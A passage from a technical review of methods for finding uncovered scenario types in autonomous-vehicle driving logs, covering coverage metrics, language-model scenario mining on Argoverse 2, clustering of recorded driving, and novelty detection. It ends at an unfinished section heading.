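That extra type is reasonable, since driving on an open road is a real situation, but it would also include moments that somebody might want to examine. If a lorry is following 5 metres behind and the lane ahead is clear, the moment matches "no leading vehicle", and time coverage counts it as covered. The ten types include little about traffic behind the ego vehicle. Actor coverage did reflect this, falling substantially when de Gelder and colleagues included vehicles to the rear. For vehicles ahead in the same lane, actor coverage was 100% only within 10 metres. At longer distances,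 the measure began to include the car in front of the leading vehicle, which is not part of any type.

De Gelder and colleagues give a more extreme case. A catalogue with two entries, "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road", has 100% time coverage of any recording, because every moment fits one or the other. The result is fixed before anyone collects the data, and it would be the same even if the recording included a fire on the road.

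Raising n is of limited help. With n = 2, those two entries score 50% because each moment matches exactly one of them, but adding "day" and "night" brings the score back to 100%.

A better defence is to run the comparison in both directions, as Möhlmann, Gerwinn and Garcia Padilla (2019) propose in *Scenario-Representativeness Checking*. They generate random concrete scenarios from the catalogue and test whether these and the recorded scenarios could have come from the same source. An entry as loose as "driving on a motorway" should do badly on this test, since most random arrangements of vehicles on a motorway look nothing like real traffic. However, the test compares scenarios only on a chosen list of requirements, so it misses any difference those requirements don't cover.

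None of these figures measures completeness, which also depends on scenario types that nobody has recorded yet.

### Searching with a sentence

Writing a rule for each entry takes time, and an engineer who has just heard about an odd incident may want an answer the same afternoon. Engineers can now use language models to search the logs with a description.

*RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) introduced the main public test of this kind of matching. It pairs 10,000 descriptions with logs from Argoverse 2, a collection of 1,000 recordings lasting 15 to 20 seconds each. The paper's own system, RefProg, gives a language model a list of 28 small functions, such as "turning", "accelerating" and "changing lanes". To find cars accelerating while changing lanes, the model writes a short program that selects the cars, applies both functions and keeps the cases where both apply. The program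 then runs on the tracks, which are the recorded paths of all the objects the perception software detected.

The two most important scores here are HOTA-Temporal and timestamp balanced accuracy. HOTA-Temporal runs from 0 to 100 and measures whether the system picked out the right objects at the right times. It is the geometric mean of a detection score (marking the objects that fit, only while they fit) and an association score (tracking the same object from one moment to the next), averaged over 19 levels of strictness about position. Timestamp balanced accuracy measures whether the system marked the right moments, regardless of which objects it chose. It averages the percentage of moments with a match that the system marked and the percentage of moments without one that it left unmarked, so a system that always answers "no" gets 50.

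RefProg scored 64.8 on HOTA-Temporal with hand-labelled tracks and 50.1 with the best automatic tracks. Tracking errors therefore lowered the score by about 15 points, but even with correct tracks the programs fell 35 points short of a perfect score. Davidson and colleagues found that language models often reversed a relationship, so that a search for bicycles in front of a car returned cars in front of bicycles. RefProg also failed when no function could express the request, as with rain or darkness.

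Many entrants in the 2026 Argoverse 2 scenario mining challenge tried to fix these faults. AutoMine, which Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, came third on HOTA-Temporal with 36.38 (the winner scored 38.50) and first on timestamp balanced accuracy with 77.21. These scores shouldn't be compared with those from 2025. RefProg itself scores only 26.27 on the 2026 leaderboard, which Deng, Xue and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge*.

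AutoMine's largest gain came from better functions, which raised its HOTA-Temporal on the validation logs from 24.04 to 31.46. Some of the new functions use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to identify things that tracks don't record, such as the colour of a traffic light, the road surface or cargo tied to a roof. AutoMine also runs each program on real logs and returns a summary of the results to the language model, which can then correct the code. One common fault was a threshold so strict that the program found nothing, a result that an engineer looking for gaps could mistake for a scenario the fleet had never met.

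A balanced accuracy of 77 is also less useful on a fleet log than it sounds. A system could score 77 by marking 70% of the relevant moments and wrongly marking 16% of the others. In RefAV, four-fifths of the descriptions have a match in their log. If the scenario instead filled one minute of a ten-hour drive, the system would find 42 seconds of it, along with about an hour and a half of false alarms.

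Several teams use images to reduce false alarms or computation. Deng and colleagues show the frames to a vision-language model after the program has run, and discard the result if the model classifies the event as absent. In *SMc2f*, Chen and Greer (2026) first compare the description with short stretches of video, then run the program only on the closest matches. Both steps can only remove candidates, so neither design recovers a scenario that the program or the image comparison misses.

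A vision-language model can also check recordings against an entire catalogue. In *SCOUT* (2025), Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, from Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, labelled 90,000 fleet recordings against 68 types of traffic conflict. A mostly automated tool, designed by experts, labelled 10,000 of them. The researchers fine-tuned a vision-language model on 8,000 of these, and it then answered yes or no to every type for the remaining 80,000 recordings. On the 2,000 recordings held back for testing, its answers matched the reference labels on every type 76.2% of the time. The researchers also trained a smaller model to imitate the first, using data that the car's perception software had already computed. It was slightly less accurate but took 7.3 seconds per recording instead of 69.4, or roughly 180 hours of computing instead of 1,700 for all 90,000 recordings.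 Recordings that match none of the 68 types belong in the remainder, but about one recording in four has at least one wrong label, so some of those will be familiar conflicts that the model overlooked.

### Checking formulas on 850 logs

A language model may write a different program each time someone asks the same question. Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, avoid this by writing each scenario as a fixed formula. Their software turns each video frame into a scene graph, in which the nodes are objects and the links are relations such as "in the same lane" or "directly in front of". For a cut-in from the right, they define three conditions:

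- A: the other vehicle is in the next lane to the right, nearby and heading the same way, and the ego vehicle is moving.
- B: the other vehicle is in the ego vehicle's lane, ahead and to one side.
- C: the other vehicle is in that lane, directly ahead, and closer than a set distance.

The scenario is then A ∧ (A U (B ∧ (B U (C ∧ F¬C)))). U means "until" and F means "eventually", so A has to hold until B begins, B until C begins, and C has to end at some point. RefProg's and-or-not operators can't express this order directly. Because C has to end, the formula as written rejects a 15-second log in which a car cuts in and is still close ahead when the recording stops.

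Ramdhan and colleagues checked their formulas on 850 Argoverse 2 logs. A conventional rule had found 64 cut-ins from the right, and the results depended heavily on what went into the graphs:

| Data in the scene graph | Share of the 64 cut-ins found | Share of reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 28% | 39% |
| Camera, positions and speeds | 78% | 85% |
| Camera, positions, speeds and map | 78% | 94% |

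Many of the misses came from broken tracks, because the software had split 34% of the tracked objects into two or more identities. The figures measure agreement with another rule that uses the same definition of a cut-in, so they can't show whether that definition is good. People checked only a sample of 30 benchmark scenarios for car-following and cut-ins.

The method is more interesting for scenarios that tracks alone can't identify. Ramdhan and colleagues wanted to find school buses that had stopped with their stop sign out. Argoverse 2 had none, so they added seven dashcam videos of them. They asked a vision-language model about each frame, and it found the sign in all seven videos, but it also reported a sign in seven logs that had none.

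Of the 55 cut-ins that the method extracted, none happened in rain or snow, and seven happened on wet roads. Sorting cut-ins by weather is useful to an engineer because each empty category is something to look for. But the 850 logs last 15 seconds each, which is about three and a half hours of driving in total. Finding no cut-ins in snow is therefore weak evidence of how often they happen on the road, and stronger evidence that this dataset can't support a claim about them.

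### Waymo's "Others"

Waymo, which has a very large fleet, sorts the 4,021 short recordings of rare driving in its WOD-E2E dataset into eleven categories (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *WOD-E2E*). Nine have names that describe the situation, such as construction, cyclists, cut-ins and special vehicles. The tenth, "Spotlight", holds challenging scenarios that people picked by hand, although the table of search criteria describes it as a search by Google's Gemini model for certain unusual objects. The eleventh, "Others", holds scenarios that fit none of the other categories, and it is the only one without search criteria.

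In a case study, Xu and colleagues ran their search on 6,391,012 miles of logs, and it selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Reviewers kept about 30% of those miles, or 0.03% of the total. Xu and colleagues treat this figure as a measure of how rare such events are, but it is closer to a lower bound on their frequency. Reviewers looked only at what the search had selected, so the figure excludes any strange events that met none of the search criteria.

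The same problem makes "Others" hard to interpret. Its existence shows that the ten other categories didn't cover everything Waymo wanted to keep, but it shows little else, because the category has no criteria for inclusion. Its share of the dataset doesn't measure how much rare driving the taxonomy misses, since most of that driving would never have entered the dataset. The 0.6% of crashes under "other" in the American pre-crash typology is more informative, because the analysts had to assign every crash in their sample to a category.

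The named categories may also be too broad, which is a milder form of the problem with the two-entry motorway catalogue. "Foreign Object Debris" covers animals and broken glass, but also flooded roads and roadside fires. A flooded road will therefore never appear in "Others", even though a system that can steer around a cardboard box may not be able to handle deep water.

### What a query can find

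Every method here starts from something a person has already described, as a tag, a function, a formula or a sentence. This makes the methods well suited to finding missing combinations. If the catalogue contains cut-ins, snow and curves, software can count the examples of each pairing and list the pairings that have none, though someone still has to judge which of them matter. De Gelder and colleagues note that some pairings hardly ever occur, such as a cut-in on a single-lane road.

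Queries can also help with missing details once somebody suspects one. An engineer who has seen a release fail on a low flatbed trailer can search the images for more such trailers, but had no reason to search for them before the failure.

A missing scenario type is harder to find because engineers can't query the logs for an event nobody has thought of. Once someone thinks of a ladder falling off a van, they can find every recorded example. Until then, a recording of one sits either among the unmatched recordings, with thousands of mistagged lane changes, or under a label broad enough to include it. Engineers can make the unmatched recordings easier to search by grouping similar ones before anyone tries to name them.

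## Grouping unlabelled driving into scenario types

Clustering software groups similar recordings without a predefined list of types. Engineers can run it on the recordings that no catalogue entry matched, or on a whole log to see whether the groups match the catalogue. They first cut the log into segments, then decide which measurements represent a segment, how to calculate the difference between two segments, and how many groups to form. Finally, a person looks at each group and decides whether it deserves a name.

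### Where one segment ends and the next begins

The simplest method is to cut the log into segments of about ten seconds. Langner, Grolig and colleagues, in *Logical Scenario Derivation by Clustering Dynamic-Length-Segments Extracted from Real-World-Driving-Data*, object that fixed cuts can split one bend between two segments or put two situations into one. They had 8,432 km of test drives from ten countries and wanted scenarios for a cruise-control function that looks ahead to bends, slopes and speed limits. They therefore started a new segment whenever the street type, the speed limit, the surroundings (urban, rural or motorway) or the curviness of the road changed. This suits a function that responds mainly to the road, but another car cutting in on a long straight does not start a new segment.

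In *Clustering of the Scenario Space for the Assessment of Automated Driving*, Kerber, Wagner and colleagues instead divided the highD motorway recordings according to lane changes. Each segment runs from the first of several overlapping lane changes to the last. The 110,516 vehicles produced 46,681 segments, but about 60% of the vehicles produced none because nobody near them changed lanes. If one of those vehicles braked hard at the end of a queue, that event would be left out of the data used for clustering.

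*Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data and their Domain-Knowledge-Guided Clustering* (Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues, 2026) looks for changes in what the ego vehicle does, such as a switch from steady speed to braking. Its rules found 109 of 119 hand-marked changes, with 38 false alarms. A neural network that clustered snippets and looked for jumps between clusters found 86, with 199 false alarms.

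This method is meant to start a new scenario when the correct behaviour changes, for example when another vehicle cuts in and the ego vehicle must slow down to restore a safe gap. But recordings show only what the driver did. If the driver should have braked for the cut-in and didn't, the software detects no change and starts no new segment, so it misses one of the moments a tester would most like to see.

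### Comparing recordings of different lengths

Two lane changes rarely take the same amount of time, so software can't compare them by subtracting one list of measurements from the other. Dynamic time warping solves this by letting one moment in the first recording match several moments in the second.

Suppose two cars move into the next lane, and a camera measures their sideways position once a second. The hesitant driver's readings are 0, 0, 2 and 4 metres, and the prompt driver's are 0, 2 and 3 metres. The software fills in a table with one row for each of the hesitant driver's readings and one column for each of the prompt driver's. Each cell holds the difference between its two readings, plus the smallest total among the cells directly above, directly to the left, and diagonally above and to the left.

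| Hesitant ↓ / Prompt → | 0 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom right cell gives the distance between the series, which is 1. The match with the smallest total distance pairs both of the hesitant driver's zeros with the prompt driver's single zero, then 2 with 2, and 4 with 3. The extra second of hesitation adds nothing to the distance, which comes entirely from the 1-metre difference in the last pair.

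That helps if the two manoeuvres belong to one type, but less so if the danger depends on timing, because a car that swerves across in one second can be measured as similar to one that drifts across in five.

### Clustering 760 motorway drives

In *Clustering Traffic Scenarios Using Mental Models as Little as Possible* (2020), Hauer, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues tried to derive scenario types with minimal reliance on an expert's "mental model", the expert's idea of what distinguishes one type from another. They used two highD recordings, each covering 420 metres of straight motorway. They counted each car's passage through the camera's view as one segment, which gave 346 segments on the two-lane road and 414 on the three-lane road. Most segments lasted 8 to 12 seconds.

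Their procedure had five steps:

1. For each segment, they tracked up to eight neighbours within 60 metres of the ego vehicle: one ahead and one behind in its own lane, and one ahead, one alongside and one behind in each adjacent lane. One series recorded the distance to each neighbour along the road and another the distance across it, making 16 series. If a position was empty, they entered 0.
2. They normalised each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This keeps the shape and discards the size, so a gap that shrinks steadily from 50 to 40 metres looks the same as one that shrinks from 15 to 5.
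3. They used dynamic time warping to compare every segment with every other, one series at a time. A two-lane segment then had 346 × 16 = 5,536 numbers, which were its distances from all the segments on all the series.
4. They rescaled these numbers to run from 0 to 1 and applied principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated numbers with a few combinations of them. Fifteen combinations preserved 95% of the variation.
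5. They grouped the segments with k-means. This algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns each segment to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.

Somebody has to choose k, the number of groups. Hauer and colleagues tried every value from 2 up to the number of segments and calculated the silhouette score for each. For one segment, let a be its average distance from the other members of its group and b its average distance from the members of the nearest other group. Its score is:

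s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A segment with a = 2 and b = 8 scores 0.75, and a segment that is closer to another group than to its own scores below zero. The average over all segments was highest with two groups. On the two-lane road, these were the cars in the left lane and the cars in the right lane, because cars in each lane had neighbours on one side only. A car that changed lanes went into the group for the lane where it had spent longer, so the best-scoring grouping had no separate group for lane changes.

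Many larger values of k had scores too similar to choose between, so Hauer and colleagues used the elbow method, which is based on the total squared distance between the segments and their group centres. This total falls as k grows and reaches zero when every segment has its own group, so the method uses the value of k at the bend in the curve, after which adding groups reduces the total only slightly. The Kneedle algorithm put the bend at 57 groups for the two-lane road and 78 for the three-lane road.

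The researchers then inspected the groups by hand and counted 38 distinct scenario types among the 57 groups and 67 among the 78. In one, the ego vehicle drives in the left lane with another vehicle behind it, passes a vehicle to its right, and then moves in ahead of that vehicle. This is much more specific than the "lane change" an expert might have written down.

It is hard to judge whether the grouping is too specific. The two-lane groups have about six members on average, so many of the types are based on a minute or less of driving. Hauer and colleagues did not compare their 38 types with an expert-built catalogue, so we can't tell from their experiment whether experts would have missed any of them.

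### Other ways to measure similarity

Kerber and colleagues defined their own distance measure. They divide the area around the ego vehicle into eight slots and compare two segments slot by slot. If both segments have a vehicle in a slot, the difference is the distance between the two positions divided by 95 metres, the length of the longest slot. If neither has one, the difference is 0, and if only one does, it is 1.5. For example, if the car ahead is 20 metres away in one segment and 39 metres away in the other, and the only other difference is that one segment has a car alongside, the distance at that moment is 19/95 + 1.5 = 1.7. The researchers' choice of 1.5 gives an extra vehicle more weight than any difference in position within a slot.

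Kerber and colleagues then used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each segment in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until the distance between them exceeds a cut-off. They lowered the cut-off by hand until plots of the groups looked uniform, then used the same kind of plot as evidence that the groups were good.

A distance measure like this is awkward when the data mix units, because somebody has to decide how many metres of gap are equivalent to 10 km/h of speed. Kruber, Wurst and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised and Supervised Learning with the Random Forest Algorithm*, avoid that choice by using decision trees. They calculated 47 features for each of 5,131 simulated motorway segments and trained 300 trees to tell these segments from random noise. Each tree sorts segments through a series of yes/no tests, such as whether the gap ahead is below some value.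 Two segments are similar if they take much the same path through the tree. If their paths cover five different nodes in total and share two of them, their similarity in that tree is 2/5. The final similarity is the average over all the trees. The researchers displayed the similarities as a coloured grid and picked out 100 groups by eye.

Fixed slots suit motorways better than city junctions, where the number of road users varies and they can come from any direction. Weber, Thiem and Konigorski (2022), in *Toward Unsupervised Test Scenario Extraction for Automated Driving Systems*, represented each encounter as a 32 by 32 metre grid seen from above, with one cell per square metre. One layer shows occupied cells, two show speeds along and across the ego vehicle's direction, and two show accelerations. The grid stays the same size however many road users are at the junction, and because it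 is aligned with the ego vehicle, a left turn looks much the same from every approach road. The software builds the grid around the moment when one of the two main road users turns most sharply, which is sensible for a turn but fairly arbitrary when two cars are driving straight on.

A neural network can also learn the representation by turning each segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that should place similar segments near each other. Balasubramanian, Wurst and colleagues (2021), in *Traffic Scenario Clustering by Iterative Optimisation of Self-Supervised Networks*, first trained a network on a task that needs no human labels: identifying which of the 24 possible orders four shuffled snapshots of traffic were in. To do this well, the network has to learn how vehicles usually move. The researchers then trained it on some labelled scenario types, and finally adjusted it on unlabelled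 segments using a form of random-forest similarity.

### How the groups compare with known types

Most of these methods have had little testing against labels.

| Study | Data | Groups | Check against labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauer and colleagues | 760 motorway segments filmed by drone | 57 and 78 | None; the researchers inspected the groups |
| Langner and colleagues | 8,432 km of test drives | 24 | None; the researchers inspected examples |
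| Kerber and colleagues | Subsets of 46,681 motorway segments filmed by drone | Depends on a hand-set cut-off | None; the researchers inspected plots |
| Kruber and colleagues | 5,131 simulated motorway segments | 100 | None; the researchers picked the groups by eye |
| Weber and colleagues | 369 encounters between vehicles at one urban junction | 41 | 84% agreement with ten rule-based labels |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | 4,480 motorway segments of seven known types | 3 | 81% accuracy on three types whose labels were hidden |
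| Roßberg and colleagues | 16,768 motorway lane changes filmed by drone | 64 | Rule-based labels, also used in training |

The two accuracy figures measure different things. Weber and colleagues gave each group the label that most of its members had, then counted how many encounters matched. A single group would score 35%, because 130 of the 369 encounters were one vehicle following another, and putting each encounter in its own group would score 100%. The score therefore means little without the number of groups. They chose 41 groups because the score had levelled off by then, and they note that the rule-based labels can also be wrong.

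The results for 20 groups illustrate what 76% agreement means. Nine of the groups contained only one label, but they were mostly small and held just 79 of the 369 encounters. Another group, with 26 encounters, combined vehicles following each other with vehicles turning, and its most common label fitted only 35% of them. These subtypes separated almost perfectly when the researchers allowed 32 groups.

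Weber and colleagues also compared three algorithms on the same grids. Hierarchical clustering did best, k-means was often close behind, and density-based clustering, which looks for crowded regions of the data, did clearly worse. Hauer and colleagues had also tried a density-based method and found its groups hard to interpret.

The score in the Balasubramanian study is stricter because it matches groups to types one-to-one. The researchers treated four of the seven types as labelled and hid the labels of the other three. On the hidden types, ordinary k-means scored 39% and the full method scored 81%. Without the labelled examples, the full method's score fell to 56.5%, so knowing some types helped a great deal in finding others.

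It is less clear whether this would help with a type nobody has thought of. In the main experiment, the labelled types included a cut-in from the left, and the hidden types included a cut-in from the right. The researchers got similar scores with two other selections of types, but in all three versions at least two of the three hidden types were mirror images of labelled ones. An event such as a ladder falling off a van has no mirror image in the catalogue. The researchers also gave the software the correct number of hidden types, three. When they estimated this number with the silhouette score, they got four.

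### The dispute over prior knowledge

Hauer and colleagues argue that an expert listing scenario types may overlook some or divide traffic up in an unhelpful way, and that choosing features for clustering introduces the same bias. *An Unsupervised Random Forest Clustering Technique for Automatic Traffic Scenario Categorization* (Kruber, Wurst and Botsch, 2020), one of their examples, describes each simulated encounter with ten chosen features, including whether each vehicle had braked. In *Fahrsequenz-Clustering zur datenbasierten Szenarienanalyse für die Validierung urbaner automatisierter Fahrfunktionen*, a 2024 dissertation on clustering urban driving, Lennart Ries is also wary of expert lists, noting that human judgement is subject to cognitive biases, and proposes analysing traffic recordings as a further source of scenarios.

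Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the 16 distance series is itself a mental model, though they call it a minimal one. They also point out that clustering can't separate scenarios by weather if the data don't include it.

The 16 series omit more than the weather. Suppose the ego vehicle and the car 30 metres ahead both brake from 100 to 40 km/h, keeping the same gap, with no other road users nearby. All 16 series stay flat, as they would if both cars had cruised at 100 km/h. Hauer's method therefore cannot distinguish emergency braking in a column of traffic from an uneventful drive, though the braking feature that Hauer and colleagues object to would. The series also omit vehicle type, so the method groups a low flatbed trailer with hatchbacks. The representation makes fewer assumptions about what matters, but it is not neutral, because the choice of measurements determines which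 differences can affect the grouping.

Roßberg and colleagues instead reintroduce expert knowledge. Their network compresses each lane-change segment and assigns it to one of 64 groups. During training, it must also predict, from the group alone, a rule-based label for the ego vehicle's change of behaviour and a score for how strongly each neighbour influences the ego vehicle. The scores come from a physics-inspired model in which vehicles repel one another, more strongly in the direction of travel.

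To test this, the researchers added a distant car to 50 segments. It drove at constant speed and had no effect on the ego vehicle, so each altered segment should have stayed in the same group as the original. Only 6.8% did without the expert knowledge, compared with 56.8% with it. These percentages fit a sample of 44 rather than 50, so they probably represent 3 and 25 segments. The low result is a serious problem for the low-knowledge approach, since a grouping that changes when an irrelevant car appears in the distance is not much use as a catalogue. Even with the expert knowledge, more than four in ten segments changed groups.

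Roßberg and colleagues also report that the groups became much purer, with the average entropy (a measure of how mixed the predicted labels are, from 0 to about 3.3) falling from 3.01 to 1.24. This result is weaker because they measured purity with the same rule-based labels that had guided the training. They had also set the training weight of the part that predicts those labels to zero in the version without expert knowledge, so that version could hardly have scored well.

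Both sides seem to be right, but about different tasks. Expert knowledge helps engineers sort a million ordinary lane changes into stable categories, and the Balasubramanian results also support this. But training the software to reproduce those categories makes it harder to find out whether they are wrong. A group that cuts across the known manoeuvres might be a discovery, yet Roßberg's training method penalises it. Neither Hauer and colleagues nor Roßberg and colleagues tested discovery directly, for example by deleting a type from an existing catalogue and checking whether clustering recovered it.

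Hauer and colleagues recommend deriving types both by hand and by clustering, and comparing the results. Clustering more than once, with different measurements each time, would also make sense, because the column of braking cars disappears in a clustering based on distances but should show up in one that includes acceleration.

### Recognising a bad grouping

Weber and colleagues point out that clustering software returns groups even when the data contain none. A few signs can reveal groups that don't correspond to types of traffic.

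Segments are sometimes grouped by a shared speed or sensor fault rather than a shared manoeuvre. A 200-metre bend takes 24 seconds at 30 km/h but 12 at 60 km/h, so a log sampled by time holds twice as many readings of the bend from the slower car. Langner and colleagues therefore resampled their drives at one reading every 2 metres. They also had to handle error codes. Vehicle electronics often report a missing value by setting every bit to 1, which software decodes as a large number. If a missing speed limit becomes 255 km/h, the affected segments will be far from all the others and may form their own group.

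Map errors have a similar effect. One of the groups in that study consisted of long, fast motorway segments, but one of the six sampled was not on a motorway. The road had once been a federal highway, and the electronic map still listed it as one. Engineers can look for such problems by counting how many members of each group came from the same car, sensor version or day. If a supposed traffic type occurs only in one vehicle's recordings, something about that vehicle is probably the cause.

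Groups can also reflect how busy the road was. Kerber and colleagues sort segments into pools by number of vehicles and compare them only within a pool, so a cut-in with an extra car in the background can never be grouped with the same cut-in without it. There were about 53 groups in a pool with three vehicles and 139 in a pool with five, based on average group sizes of 1.89% and 0.72% of the pool's segments. Some of that increase must come from real variety, but a reviewer who finds the same cut-in in several pools should suspect that the method has split one scenario type.

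Another warning sign is that the groups change when the software is run again. K-means usually starts from random centres and can produce different groups each time. In the Weber study, its agreement with the labels sometimes fell as the number of groups rose, which the researchers attribute to this randomness. Langner and colleagues used k-medoids, a related method that uses actual segments as centres, and kept the best of five runs for each number of groups. This helps avoid a poor solution but doesn't show that the best one is stable. A more direct check is to run the software 20 times and record how often each pair of segments ends up in the same group. Hierarchical clustering always gives the same result on the same data, so the engineer has to test it by removing a random tenth of the segments and checking whether the groups stay the same.

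Searches for gaps suffer most when common types split into several groups and rare types disappear into larger ones. Hauer and colleagues found the first problem when their 57 groups contained only 38 types, which they attribute to some types being far more common than others. K-means can produce both problems at once. Suppose a single number describes each segment. There are 200 segments of ordinary car-following, spread evenly between 0 and 4, and two illegal U-turns at 10. An engineer asks for two groups, hoping to get the U-turns in one of them.

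| Grouping | Total squared distance from group centres |
|---|---|
| All car-following together, U-turns separate | 267 |
| Car-following split at 2, U-turns in the upper half | 163 |

K-means looks for the smallest total, so the second grouping wins. The engineer gets two groups of car-following, one of which contains two U-turns.

The usual accuracy scores barely reflect this. Weber and colleagues had a "special" label for oddities such as illegal U-turns. If three of their 369 encounters were U-turns and all three were grouped with ordinary turns, the agreement score would fall by only 0.8 percentage points. Asking for more groups eventually separates the U-turns, but it also splits the car-following further and gives reviewers more groups to read. Checking the few members farthest from the centre of each group takes less work, though segments that fit no group well need a separate search.

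## Flagging driving unlike anything recorded before

Novelty detection scores each log segment by how much it differs from earlier recordings. Engineers review the highest-scoring segments first, so they can find a scenario type that nobody has described, even if the log contains only one example. But a new city, a dirty lens or a mislabelled object can also produce a high score, and methods vary in which kinds of difference they measure.

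### Reconstruction and prediction errors

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. If engineers train it only on familiar driving, it should rebuild familiar segments well and unfamiliar ones badly. The novelty score is the reconstruction error, typically the squared difference between the input x and the rebuilt version x̂:

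Score = ‖x − x̂‖²

Suppose the input is the gap to the vehicle ahead, measured once a second. In ordinary following, the gaps are 30, 28, 26 and 24 metres and the network returns 30, 28, 27 and 24, so the score is 1. If the vehicle ahead stops abruptly for a ladder, the gaps might be 30, 28, 12 and 5 metres. A network trained only on gentle changes might return 29, 24, 16 and 10, for a score of 58.

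In an early use of this idea, *Estimating the Uniqueness of Test Scenarios derived from Recorded Real-World-Driving-Data using Autoencoders*, Langner, Bach and colleagues (2018) trained an autoencoder on known scenarios and treated a high reconstruction error as a sign of novelty. This method can miss a new scene that is visually simple and therefore easy to reconstruct, and it can flag a familiar street because clutter makes it hard to reconstruct.

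Prediction error is the difference between a forecast and what happened next. In *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019) had a network predict the next camera frame from several earlier ones, then compared the prediction with the real image. They defined a corner case as a relevant object, in a relevant place, that the system cannot predict. They required relevance because a large error can come from something that rarely matters to the driving, such as an aircraft that suddenly enters the picture.

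Bolte and colleagues used another network to find relevant objects. It assigns each pixel to one of 19 classes, eight of which count as relevant: people, riders and six kinds of vehicle. A ladder belongs to none of the 19, but the network still has to give it one of those labels. If it labels the ladder "road", the ladder doesn't count towards the score. Bolte and colleagues acknowledge that such networks label unknown objects as known ones, and leave fixing this to later work.

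### Isolation in an embedding

Other methods embed each segment and measure how isolated it is, for example by its average distance from the five nearest earlier segments.

Wurst, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty Detection and Analysis of Traffic Scenario Infrastructures in the Latent Space*, applied novelty detection to road layouts. They used OpenStreetMap data to draw overhead images of 100-metre squares and trained a network on sets of three. Two of the places in each set had lanes that connected in the same way, such as two four-exit roundabouts, and the third did not. Training moved the matching pair closer together in the embedding and the third place further away. They then treated motorways as known and tested whether the method flagged rural and inner-city roads as novel.

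They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unknown image scores higher than a randomly chosen known one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their best networks reached 0.956, against 0.855 for an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The gap is less impressive than it looks because the autoencoder had trained only on motorways, while the embedding network had trained on about 70,000 images that included roundabouts, crossings and single-lane roads. Developers can reasonably train on a whole public map, which saves them from retraining the network each time a new layout becomes known. But the test doesn't show how the network would handle a kind of road missing from its training data.

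An isolation forest measures isolation without calculating distances. Each of its trees splits the data at random values of random features until every segment is on its own. Unusual segments tend to need fewer splits. If h is a segment's average number of splits and c is the number expected for a sample of that size, the score is:

Score = 2^(−h/c)

With samples of 256 segments, c is about 10.2. A segment that needs 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that needs only five scores 0.71.

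Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, applied a version of this to 100 hours of test drives in Europe, cut into six-second windows. They first passed the data through neural networks with random weights, so that the trees could isolate unusual combinations of individually ordinary values. The features covered changes in speed, the weather, the road surface, lane keeping and the risk of collision, so a ladder in the next lane would not affect them unless somebody reacted to it.

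### Allowing the answer "none of the known types"

An ordinary classifier assigns every scenario to one of the types it was trained on, so it will put a ladder falling off a van under whichever type fits best. Open-set recognition adds an "unknown" option.

In *Open-set Recognition based on the Combination of Deep Learning and Ensemble Method*, Balasubramanian, Kruber and colleagues (2021) had 200 decision trees vote on the type of each segment. Using separate examples of the known types, they worked out how many votes a correctly classified segment normally gets. If a new segment's winning type has unusually few votes, the software labels the segment unknown. They illustrated this with handwritten digits, training the trees only on 0 to 5. Most images of 0 got more than 180 votes for "0", while many images of 6 to 9 got only about 80.

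They then tried the method on motorway driving. As in Balasubramanian's clustering study, they hid three of seven scenario types, here choosing them at random in each of five trials. Their method's F-score, which combines precision (the share of reports that are correct) and recall (the share of cases found), averaged 0.77 over the types. A simpler method, which rejected any segment for which a neural network's top confidence score was below 0.5, scored 0.64. When they kept all seven motorway types as known and used roundabouts as the unknown, their method scored 0.93, but this test is easier because roundabouts look very little like motorways.

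### Asking a vision-language model what is odd

Some oddities are hard to recognise without general knowledge. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) collects real cases from public reports of automated-vehicle failures, including a truck carrying a poster of mountains. A vision-language model may recognise the poster as a picture, but a score based on vehicle tracks can't account for it because the tracks record only the truck.

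The simplest approach is to ask a model to rate each clip. *nuReasoning* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to list a clip's unusual elements, assess rarity and safety separately, and score the clip from 1 to 10. A clip counts as valuable only if the unusual element clearly changes what the car does. This rule excludes the clip of the aircraft in the sky. Taken literally, it also excludes a clip of a car driving straight at a ladder without slowing, the clip a tester would most want to see.

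Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, avoid this problem by having a model predict the right action from video that stops before the outcome. Software then compares the prediction with the car's actual movement. On 235 clips, the method caught 77% of inappropriate actions and wrongly flagged 12% of appropriate ones. A one-step check of the video caught 54% and wrongly flagged 7%. The clips were computer-generated, so results on real footage could be worse.

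Searching written descriptions for unusual scenes takes fewer resources. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) uses a language model to extract scene elements from the descriptions, then scores each element's rarity by inverse document frequency. This is commonly log(N/n), where N is the number of descriptions and n is the number that mention the element. With natural logarithms, an element in 10 of 100,000 descriptions scores 9.2, and one in half of them scores 0.7. People then check the highest-ranked scenes, but the method can't find anything that the descriptions leave out.

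A vision-language model running in the car could flag clips before the software discards them. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) got a compressed model to respond in about half a second. But recall fell to 10.6% with a different compression format, so developers need to repeat the accuracy tests on the version that will run in the car.

### Rare, hard and dangerous

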